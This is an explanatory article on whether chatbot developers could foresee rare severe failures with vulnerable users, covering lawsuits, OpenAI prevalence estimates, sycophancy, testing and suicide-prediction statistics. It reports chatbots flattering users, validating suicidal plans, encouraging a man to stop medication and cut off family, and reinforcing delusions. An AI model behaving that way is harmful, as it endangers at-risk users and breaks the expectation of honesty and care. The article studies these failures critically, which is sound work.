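# Whether developers can foresee and prevent rare catastrophic failures of conversational AI in vulnerable users

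## Rare, severe failures and the dispute over foreseeing them

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The most widely used is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, and others include Google's Gemini and the role-playing service Character.AI. People use them for homework and office tasks, and to talk about their private troubles. Since 2023, families, journalists and police have linked a small number of deaths and psychiatric crises to long conversations with chatbots. Some of the families have sued the developers, and part of OpenAI's defence is that the use in question was unforeseeable.

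In the reported cases, a person in crisis, or one starting to form a false belief, returns to the chatbot for weeks or months. Its replies are patient and warm. When the person talks about dying or about a relative's supposed plot, the chatbot agrees, helps, or keeps the conversation going when a friend might have called someone for help. It may also recommend a helpline many times. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's online safety, told the fact-checking site PolitiFact that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harm (Tuquero, 2025). OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer.

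This kind of behaviour is a rare severe failure, meaning it occurs in a tiny share of conversations but can contribute to death, serious injury or a psychiatric crisis. The people most exposed to it are at-risk users, whose condition or circumstances (suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania, isolation, youth) make a bad reply more dangerous for them than for most people. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions (false beliefs that resist evidence). Mania is a state of abnormally high mood and energy that can badly impair judgment.

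### Three kinds of failure

The best-known suicide case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. Tuquero reports that his parents allege the chatbot validated his despair and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that he showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke terms of use that forbid using it for self-harm, and that the chatbot pointed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selectively from his chats. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the company's filing "disturbing" and objected that it faulted Adam for using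 ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

Another group of failures involves delusion and mania. In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant with no history of mental illness who fell into a sustained delusion after discussing with ChatGPT the idea that reality is a computer simulation. By her account, the replies encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and cut off friends and family. In a delusional spiral like this one, the user and chatbot reinforce a false belief turn by turn.

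The remaining kind is violence towards others. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former marketing executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of her estate is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT accepted and built upon his belief that people were conspiring to kill him. His troubles began well before those conversations, as police reports going back to 2018 describe alcoholism and suicide threats.

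Soelberg's case belongs under all three headings. The categories overlap, but they are worth separating because they pose different problems for developers. A person planning suicide often says so plainly. A growing delusion can look like curiosity about physics or religion for a long time. When a user attacks someone else, the victim may never have used the product or agreed to its terms, so a defence based on the user's own misuse fits the victim's case poorly.

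### How many people

OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). By December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026). Even a very small percentage of those users is a large number of people.

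In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of each week's users whose conversations show possible signs of psychosis or mania, explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the weekly audience at more than 800 million that month, and Tuquero used his figure to convert the first two shares into numbers of people. The table adds the same calculation for emotional attachment and repeats the calculations for the December 2026 audience. This assumes that the shares have stayed the same, but they may well have changed, since OpenAI has changed its models since October 2025.

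| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

Adding the rows together would count some people more than once, because one person can show more than one kind of sign. Each row also covers a single week. The number of people over a year is probably much larger, because different people are in crisis in different weeks.

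OpenAI calls the estimates provisional and explains why by comparing detection to medical screening. Suppose a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time. Among a million people, the test will find 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it will also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. Automatic detection of distress in chats has the same problem when the base rate, meaning how common a condition is in the population, is very low. A slight change in the detector can greatly change an estimate such as 0.07%.

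The table shows how many people appeared to be in trouble, not how many ChatGPT failed. Most of them may have received a good reply. The table also does not show that ChatGPT caused the trouble, since any population this large includes many people who are suicidal or psychotic. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 had cut the rate of inadequate replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not give the rate itself, so nobody outside the company can work out how many conversations go wrong. Purely as an illustration, if the chatbot failed badly with one in a thousand of the 1.2 million people who showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1,200 people a week.

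### How developers train, test and release a chatbot

To build a chatbot, developers first train a program called a large language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The model can then continue a passage, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. In the next stage, post-training, people compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model on these preferences to score new replies as a person might, then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores.

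People tend to like answers that agree with them, and this preference enters the product at this stage. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2023 that human raters, and the scoring models fitted to their judgments, sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a true one. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user regardless of the truth or the user's interest. For most people the result is too much praise for a weak essay, but the same tendency can lead a model to agree with a man who suspects his mother of poisoning him.

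Developers then run pre-release tests, meaning any measurement of a model's behaviour before the public can use it. In a simple test, the tester sends a fixed list of messages, and a grader (a person or another model) labels each reply as acceptable or not. In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly to find its failures. A multi-turn test runs a whole conversation rather than one question and one reply. It more closely matches the cases above, because a model that handles the opening message well can still respond badly to the two-hundredth.

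The makers of a test also choose whom it represents. A random sample of ordinary conversations would contain very few people in crisis. OpenAI says that for this reason it does not rely only on measurements of everyday use, and before release it also tests the model on scenarios chosen because they are likely to draw a bad reply. Such a test set is an enriched sample, in which at-risk users or dangerous situations are far more common than in ordinary use. Enrichment makes failures easier to find, but the failure rate in the sample cannot be read as the rate in ordinary use. In October 2025, OpenAI's new model met the company's standards in 91% of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. This does not mean that 9% of real conversations on the subject go wrong, because the real ones are mostly easier and a reply can fall short of the standard without endangering anybody.

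Even experts do not fully agree on what counts as a failure. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI, and agreement between them ranged from 71% to 77%.

After releasing a product, developers repeatedly replace the model behind it, often under the same name, and each replacement needs its own tests. They add safeguards around the model, such as parental controls and reminders to take a break. They can also monitor the product by measuring the model's behaviour, or its users' outcomes, in real use.

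### The argument that nobody could have foreseen it

OpenAI's answer to the Raine family contains the idea in compressed form. Booth (2025), in *USA*, quotes the company's court filing, which attributes the boy's death, so far as it had any "cause", to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The word "unforeseeable" stands there in a lawyer's list. A fuller case for it, one that any developer could make, has four premises:

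1. The harm depends on facts about the user that the developer cannot see.
2. The failures are too rare to appear in tests.
3. What a developer can neither see nor test for, it cannot foresee.
4. Nobody is responsible for preventing what they cannot foresee.

If all four are true, developers are not responsible for these deaths and crises.

Both sides of the dispute have some merit. Before release, a developer doesn't know who the individual users will be, and afterwards it sees only what they type. The same encouraging sentence may help one reader and worsen an illness that another has not mentioned. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that warning signs can be "spread across messages, or buried within otherwise ordinary conversations". But those signs are still in the conversation, so a system that looks for them may find them.

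OpenAI's figures show how rarity limits testing. At its reported rates, a random sample of 1,000 weekly users would include, on average, one or two people with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and about half of such samples would include nobody with signs of psychosis or mania. The test would detect a failure only if the model failed with one of those few people. This limit may not apply to samples enriched with vulnerable users, so a developer who cites rarity as a defense has to show that no practicable test would have caught the failure.

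A developer may be able to foresee a failure it has neither seen nor tested for, for example from what psychiatrists already understand about delusions or what happened with earlier chatbots. Foreseeability also depends on how specific the prediction has to be. Nobody could have named Adam Raine in advance, but it was much easier to predict that some suicidal teenagers would confide in a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people. Few would blame a company for what it had no means of knowing, though many would if it had the means and chose not to look.

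### The opposing view

Critics of the companies argue that this kind of harm was known and that targeted tests and safeguards were available. In November 2025 seven plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o, the model Raine used, and cut short its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025). Eight state attorneys general made a broader claim in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises their complaints as alleging that whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs had indicated that OpenAI should know of the dangers, and that the company moved from one release to the next without enough testing. These are allegations, and to prove them the plaintiffs and attorneys general would have to show that a test existed, or could have existed, at the time of release, and that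 it would have changed the decision.

Some evidence on the first half comes from outside the courts. Fortune (2025) reported that an outside group whose members posed as 13-year-olds had obtained harmful replies from ChatGPT. People without access to the company's systems could therefore probe for this kind of failure simply by posing as the kind of user they were worried about. The report appeared after Raine's death, so it shows that such a test was feasible, but not that anyone at OpenAI had seen its result beforehand.

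OpenAI reported that the version of GPT-5 it released on August 15, 2025 met the company's standards in 27% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations related to mental health. The updated version, which it deployed on October 3 according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), scored 92%. A targeted test thus exposed a large weakness in a model already in public use. OpenAI announced at the same time that its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm, would also cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide in future releases.

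OpenAI says it uses real conversations, among other sources, to learn where risks emerge. A defender of the company could fairly reply that a test that depends on experience after release doesn't prove what the developer could have known before release. This argument is stronger for the first chatbots than for later ones, whose developers could draw on the record of earlier systems, and it weakens with each case that becomes public.

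## What can be foreseen: the kind of harm, its rate and the person harmed

Much of the argument over whether chatbot harms were "unforeseeable" is about whether a developer would have had to foresee the kind of harm, its rate or the person harmed. A fire insurer knows that houses burn, and it can estimate from past claims roughly how many of the houses it covers will burn next year, though not which ones. That is enough for it to set premiums and require smoke alarms.

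The kind of harm is what a chatbot's replies might do, such as encourage a suicidal user, feed a delusion or support someone's plan to hurt others. The rate is how often this will happen across all users. The person harmed is a particular user, such as Adam Raine. Developers could foresee the kind of harm without knowing its rate, and they could know both without knowing who will be harmed.

The argument that these failures are unforeseeable does not distinguish between the kind of harm, its rate and the person harmed. Its premises about what a developer can see and test for are nearly true of the person harmed, but they do not hold for the kind of harm, which people described in print well before the deaths of 2025. The rate is harder to foresee because researchers still do not know how many deaths and crises chatbots cause.

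### What people knew before 2025

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary had watched him build it for months and knew it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum wrote that brief contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He meant that they believed it understood them, not that they became psychotic. He had also seen how quickly people confide in a program that replies to them.

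A sign of the suicide problem came before ChatGPT existed. In October 2020, Nabla, a French health technology company, tested GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, with invented patients. One asked whether he should kill himself, and the model answered that he should.

Most of the record dates from 2023. In February, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot produced disturbing messages in a long conversation with a journalist. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots for mental health safety, cites this conversation as a case where the trouble emerged late. Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4, published in March, listed advice or encouragement for self-harm among the harmful content the model might produce.

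The same month, the Belgian press reported the death of a man in his thirties who had talked for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. He was extremely anxious about climate change. According to his widow, who shared the conversations with journalists, the chatbot encouraged his belief that he could give up his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. Chai's founder acknowledged the case and said the company was working on the model's safety.

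In May the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity that was closing its human helpline, took down its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had given them weight-loss advice. Researchers had designed Tessa to give fixed replies, but the company running it had since added generative AI. The case involved no known death, but it showed that a chatbot could give ordinary advice to the very people for whom it was dangerous.

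Two warnings about delusion and violence followed that summer. In July, prosecutors told a British court that a chatbot on the companion app Replika had encouraged Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen. In August, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, which he thought likely. A chatbot feels like a real person even though the user knows it isn't one, and he suspected that this contradiction could feed a delusion. One of his imaginary patients stays up all night with a chatbot working out how to save the planet, then emails the plan to Al Gore.

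Developers were meanwhile studying sycophancy. In December 2022, Anthropic researchers published tests in which larger models were more likely to repeat back a user's stated opinions. The company's 2023 work on flattering answers, mentioned earlier, covered assistants from several developers, including OpenAI.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son that February. She alleged that he had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters and that the company had marketed an untested product. Character.AI expressed its sorrow, announced new protections for minors and asked the court to dismiss the case, but the judge declined. In August, two months before the suit, *Do AI Chatbots Incite Harmful Behaviours in Mental Health Patients?* (Patel and Hussain, 2024) had warned that AI could misguide a vulnerable person, even into committing a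 serious offence. OpenAI wrote the same month, in its safety report on GPT-4o, that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with the model. It added that users might form social relationships with the model and need other people less, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships.

### What nobody predicted

None of these warnings included an estimate of how many users would be affected. Nobody predicted that an update could make a widely used model markedly more sycophantic within days, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Østergaard expected harm among people already prone to psychosis, but Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, had no history of mental illness.

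Østergaard's explanation has also shifted. His editorial stressed how realistic the conversation feels, but he now puts more weight on chatbots agreeing with users. In *New research*, a statement from his university, Aarhus, he says that chatbots have "an inherent tendency to validate the user's beliefs". The developers who measured that tendency before 2025 mostly wrote about wrong answers and biased opinions, so the psychiatric warning and the technical finding seem to have developed separately, and someone at a developer would have had to connect them.

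### Does the record only look convincing afterwards?

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave participants an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. Participants who were told that one of the outcomes had happened judged it more likely, based on the facts in the account, than those who were told no outcome. In a further experiment he asked participants to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the bias persisted.

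Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed in 1995 that knowing the outcome can affect judgments of blame. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against a possible flood, and 24% thought it worthwhile. Other participants received the same evidence but were also told that a flood had happened, and 57% of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

Press coverage of Østergaard can lead readers to make the same mistake. Dolan (2025) wrote in *ChatGPT psychosis?* that the editorial had sounded speculative in 2023 and now looked "uncomfortably prescient". Both descriptions can be fair. Østergaard had no documented cases to report when he wrote the editorial. A 2025 article from his university, Aarhus, *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, describes the task ahead as moving "from gut feeling to research".

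Dated documents solve part of the problem, since nobody has to rely on memory for what the editorial contained, but the problem of selection remains. In 2023 people also warned that chatbots would swamp elections with disinformation, help amateurs build weapons and leak private data. A developer reading all of this faced a long list of dangers, which looks shorter to anyone who now picks out only the ones that came true. A developer could also have been somewhat reassured by the decades after ELIZA, when simple chatbots were common and serious harm was rarely reported.

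The companies' actions before they knew the outcome are better evidence, because hindsight cannot have influenced them. OpenAI included encouragement of self-harm in its own list of dangers in March 2023. Microsoft shortened its chatbot's conversations because long ones went wrong, even though this made the product somewhat less useful. The suicide risk was therefore clearly foreseeable by the spring of 2023, including the risk that a model would behave worse as a conversation went on. The evidence that delusion was foreseeable is weaker but still substantial by the end of that year, when a developer could have read Østergaard's hypothesis alongside its own industry's research on sycophancy. The evidence for violence against others was one prominent criminal case and a short psychiatric abstract, which was enough to list it as a possible harm but hardly enough to rank it near the top.

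Østergaard reached his hypothesis without access to any company's tests or user data, so a developer could have foreseen the danger without them too.

### Why counting deaths does not give the rate

The World Health Organization estimated that there were about 727,000 suicides in 2021, and an age-adjusted rate of 8.9 per 100,000 people. At 9 per 100,000, there would be 108,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or nearly 300 a day, even if chatbots had no effect on anybody.

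This estimate is rough because chatbot users are not a random sample of humanity, and the suicide rate depends on age, sex and country. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a review of prediction methods, uses a rate of 0.01% a year (10 per 100,000) for a general population, which would mean 100,000 deaths a year per billion people. The American rate is higher, at about 15 per 100,000.

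Many people who die by suicide will have used a chatbot shortly before, and some will have told it how they felt. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a study that followed more than 80,000 people for four years. Of those who had reported suicidal thoughts nearly every day, about 10 in 3,000 died by suicide. If the same risk applied to the 1.8 million people who, on OpenAI's 2025 percentages, would now show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, about 1,500 of them would die by suicide within a year even if the chatbot contributed nothing. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the study's participants may differ greatly from OpenAI's users. Still, at this scale some users will speak of suicide to a chatbot and later die by it, so a chat log of this kind is not by itself evidence that the chatbot caused the death, and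 the chatbot's replies matter much more in judging whether it did.

To get from deaths among users to deaths caused by chatbots, one needs the rate the same people would have had without them. Suppose there are *N* users, that *r* is their yearly suicide rate without chatbots, and that chatbots multiply the risk by *R* on average. The number of deaths is then *N* × *r* × *R*, and the net number caused is *N* × *r* × (*R* − 1). A count of deaths fixes only the product of *r* and *R*. The same 90,000 deaths among a billion users would fit any of these situations:

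| Yearly rate without chatbots, per 100,000 | Average effect of chatbots on the risk | Deaths a year | Net effect of chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5% higher | 90,000 | 10,000 deaths caused |
| 9 | None | 90,000 | None |
| 10 | 10% lower | 90,000 | 10,000 deaths prevented |

Nobody outside the companies knows their users well enough to choose between 8, 9 and 10. Even a perfect estimate of the net effect would count a chatbot that caused 2,000 deaths and prevented 3,000 only as a benefit. The families of the 2,000 would still want to know whether the company could have avoided those deaths without losing the benefit.

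The same difficulty applies to psychosis. A 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated about 27 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 270,000 in a billion users would develop psychosis for the first time each year, and a growing share of them will have been talking to a chatbot as it developed.

### Evidence from clinics

Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, said in 2025 that he had treated 12 people with psychosis-like symptoms tied to long chatbot use, mostly young adults with other vulnerabilities. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and decline, not as the primary cause of the illness. Reports like these can show that a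 chatbot agreed with a delusion and that the patient then got worse, but not what the patient would have done without the chatbot.

The research behind them is still limited. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. The seventh reports a test of chatbots on simulated users whose ideas became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced these ideas to varying degrees, especially when the user only hinted at them.

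In the largest clinical study so far, Østergaard's group in Denmark searched more than 10 million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. The terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged those of 38 patients compatible with harm from a chatbot. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five. Notes on 32 patients described apparently constructive uses, such as making sense of symptoms or easing loneliness.

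The study gives almost no information about the rate of harm. Dividing 38 by 54,000 would not produce a valid rate, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots and the notes must have missed many users, harmed or not. In Aarhus University's statement, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg" and says that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness. According to the same statement, the study does not document a direct causal relationship. It is still considerably stronger evidence for the kind of harm than newspaper reports are, because clinicians wrote the notes during ordinary treatment.

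### Which comes first, the distress or the chatbot?

Lonely and distressed people have more reason than others to seek out a chatbot, so if heavy users are unhappier, their unhappiness may have led to the use. Researchers call this reverse causation. When they can't run an experiment, they usually follow people over time to see whether unhappiness or chatbot use changes first.

Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports that increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. The study also found evidence, using a broader and more stable measure, that people who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more. Both could be true, which would be worrying because loneliness and chatbot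 use would then increase each other. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* notes that the data are self-reported and that the study's design doesn't support firm conclusions about cause.

Users of Character.AI show a similar pattern. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of them, and 439 of those again about a year later. Heavier engagement at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being. They did find an indirect link. People who engaged heavily at the start tended still to do so a year later, and those who did had slightly lower well-being. Less time with other people in person accounted for most of the association. The effects were tiny (about 0.02 to 0.03 on a standardised scale), and nearly two-thirds of the original participants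 had dropped out. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and final well-being in the same survey, so the data don't show which came first.

Researchers at Aalto University compared the Reddit posts of Replika users with those of similar people who did not use it. The Replika users' posts contained more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to the university's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The university describes the work as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. A matched comparison is better evidence than a simple survey, but people still chose whether to start using Replika, and a loss or a breakup could explain both that choice and the posts. In interviews with the researchers, users often said they had turned to an AI companion after such an event.

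### Trials, and the evidence of benefit

A randomised trial avoids reverse causation, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial in this field, a joint project of OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks, and randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end of the trial, and saw less of other people.

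The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so that last finding has the same weakness as a survey result, though reports of the trial often present it as experimental. The comparisons between the assigned groups are less clear. In the March 2025 version, voice users were slightly less lonely than text users after an adjustment for time spent. But being assigned to voice also led people to spend more time with the chatbot, and adjusting for something the treatment changed can create or hide a difference. A different version of the abstract, titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. All the participants used ChatGPT, so the trial could not show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

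Other studies have included a comparison group without a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Li and colleagues had 296 first-year students spend two weeks texting a chatbot, texting a student they didn't know, or writing short journal entries (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Texting another student reduced loneliness more than texting the chatbot did. But the chatbot appeared to ease bad moods, and the researchers cautioned that the study does not show chatbots to be harmful (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*).

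There is some evidence that these chatbots help users. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that a companion app relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did, and that users felt briefly less lonely after each session over a week. A team at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults in a trial published in 2025. Symptoms of depression fell by about half on average among those who used it for four weeks, much more than among those on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations for signs of danger, so the trial is a poor guide to the effects of a general chatbot used without supervision. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published in 2024, 30 said without prompting that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include users who had died by suicide.

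None of these trials provides direct evidence about the deaths. They measured loneliness, mood and dependence over weeks, in people who mostly used a chatbot for a few minutes a day. Participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, whereas the reported delusional spirals involved hours of use a day for weeks. The trials' average results also can't rule out that a chatbot does great harm to a few users while doing the average user no harm or a little good.

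A trial large enough to measure suicide itself is hardly possible. Suppose chatbots doubled a yearly suicide risk of 9 in 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual significance level, researchers would need to follow about 260,000 people in each of two groups for a year. To detect a 10% increase, they would need about 18 million in each. They would also have to keep one group away from chatbots.

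### How much of the rate a developer can foresee

The net number of deaths that chatbots cause is unknown, and no developer could have calculated it before release. The developers of the first popular chatbots had nothing like the decades of claims that insurers use to price fire insurance.

Developers did have the figures to estimate how many of their users were in danger. Sam Altman put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 100 million in November 2023. At the WHO's suicide rate, about 9,000 people in an audience of that size would die by suicide within a year, and many times more would consider it. Developers could have calculated this without knowing anything about individual users, so the premise that they cannot see the relevant facts is mistaken about the number of people at risk.

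With this many people exposed, zero deaths is also a poor forecast. If, for illustration, each of the 1.8 million people a week who would show signs of suicidal planning had a one-in-a-million chance that week of getting a reply that contributed to a death, there would be almost two such deaths a week and more than 90 a year. At one in a hundred million, there would still be about one a year. A developer could reasonably be unsure which rate was closer to the truth. But to expect no deaths, it would have to believe that its model practically never fails with suicidal users, and it can check that belief by testing the model.

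### Why nobody can name the person

Psychiatrists have tried for decades to predict which of their patients will die by suicide, with far more information than a chatbot company has. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. Prediction from individual risk factors was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that period.

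Combining many risk factors improves prediction, but not enough to reliably identify who will die by suicide. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 statistical models built on data from more than 14 million people. Most of the models classified people well overall, but in most of them the positive predictive value for death, the share of flagged people who later died by suicide, was 1% or less.

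Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and concluded that machine learning algorithms were no better than the old questionnaires. They also calculated how a fairly good algorithm would perform in different populations. Such an algorithm would be ten times as likely to flag people who will die by suicide as people who won't. In a general population where one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, about one in 1,000 of those flagged would die by suicide, and the other 999 would be false alarms.

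Suicide is hard to predict mainly because it is rare, and a shorter time window makes prediction harder. Teismann and colleagues modelled patients just discharged from psychiatric hospital, a group at exceptionally high risk. They estimated about 77 false alarms for each correct prediction of a suicide over a year, about 660 over a week and some 4,600 over a single day. They also note that more than half of people with suicidal thoughts tell nobody, and that the wish to die can come and go within hours.

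*Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* brings together several meta-analyses that found only a weak statistical link between suicidal thoughts and later suicide. One of them found no significant link among patients with mood disorders. So even a developer that read every message could not tell which of its suicidal users would die, and a hospital could not tell this about its suicidal patients either. OpenAI's defence is right to that extent.

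### What prediction is good for all the same

Some researchers think critics of suicide prediction set the wrong standard. Kessler and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, agreed that existing tools were suboptimal but looked for ways to improve them. Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, argued that the accuracy a tool needs depends on the intervention that follows. A safety plan and a few follow-up telephone calls, at about $96 per patient a year, would be worthwhile if at least 0.07% of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide. For a course of therapy costing about $1,088, the threshold was 0.2%. Several existing models already did better. These results come from an economic model of American primary care and depend on the assumption that calls and therapy prevent deaths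 as effectively as they prevent attempts. If that holds, a tool can save lives at a reasonable cost even when very few of the people it flags would otherwise have died by suicide.

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* illustrates both sides of the dispute. Researchers used patients' records and questionnaires to score visits to American mental health clinics for suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the suicide deaths that followed, but only 0.26% of the patients in that group died by suicide within 90 days. The researchers could identify a small group of visits that preceded about half of the deaths, but not which patients would die.

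An insurer can likewise predict a total without being able to predict individual cases. If each of a billion people has a 9 in 100,000 chance of dying by suicide in a year, and the deaths are independent, the expected total is 90,000 and the standard deviation is about 300, or a third of 1%. Chance barely changes the total, though it almost entirely determines who dies. Real totals vary more than this because economic conditions and other factors change the underlying rate. Failing to predict individual deaths therefore doesn't show that the rate is unpredictable, and it has even less bearing on whether anyone could have predicted the kind of harm.

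Most precautions don't require knowing in advance who will be harmed. Under the English guideline on self-harm, which Teismann and colleagues quote, clinicians should not use risk categories to decide who is offered treatment. Spittal and colleagues recommend that every patient treated in hospital for self-harm receive an assessment of needs and proper aftercare. Teismann and colleagues also describe an approach in which clinicians respond to the current severity of a person's suicidal thoughts and plans, without trying to predict what the person will do. Similarly, a developer can train a model not to encourage suicide or endorse a delusion, whoever the user is.

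Not knowing who is in danger matters more when a precaution can harm people who did not need it. Showing a crisis line to a thousand people who mention suicide does little harm to the 999 who would have lived. Sending the police to their homes could do more, since some of those visits would end badly. The figures on prediction also limit how well a system could pick out danger from messages. Even among patients just out of psychiatric hospital, a system that tried to identify those who would die that day would raise thousands of false alarms for each correct one.

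## How rare a failure a sample of tests can reveal

The argument that nobody could have foreseen these harms assumes that the failures are too rare to appear in tests. Whether a failure appears depends on how often it occurs, how many tests developers run and which people the tests represent. Much of this is simple arithmetic that medicine has used for decades.

### The chance of seeing a failure at all

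Suppose a chatbot fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, and a tester runs *n* conversations. Each one goes well with probability 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for another, they all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a chatbot fails once in 100 conversations, 100 tests have only a 63% chance of showing a failure. If it fails once in 10 million conversations, a million tests have about a 9.5% chance, and a tester would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance. After release, 1.2 billion weekly users would encounter this rarer failure about 120 times a week, even if each had only one conversation.

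OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a failure this rare is unlikely to appear in a million simulated conversations. Their method replays real conversations through an unreleased model, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even a risk of 1 in 200,000 per reply would give a conversation with 200 replies about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a failure.

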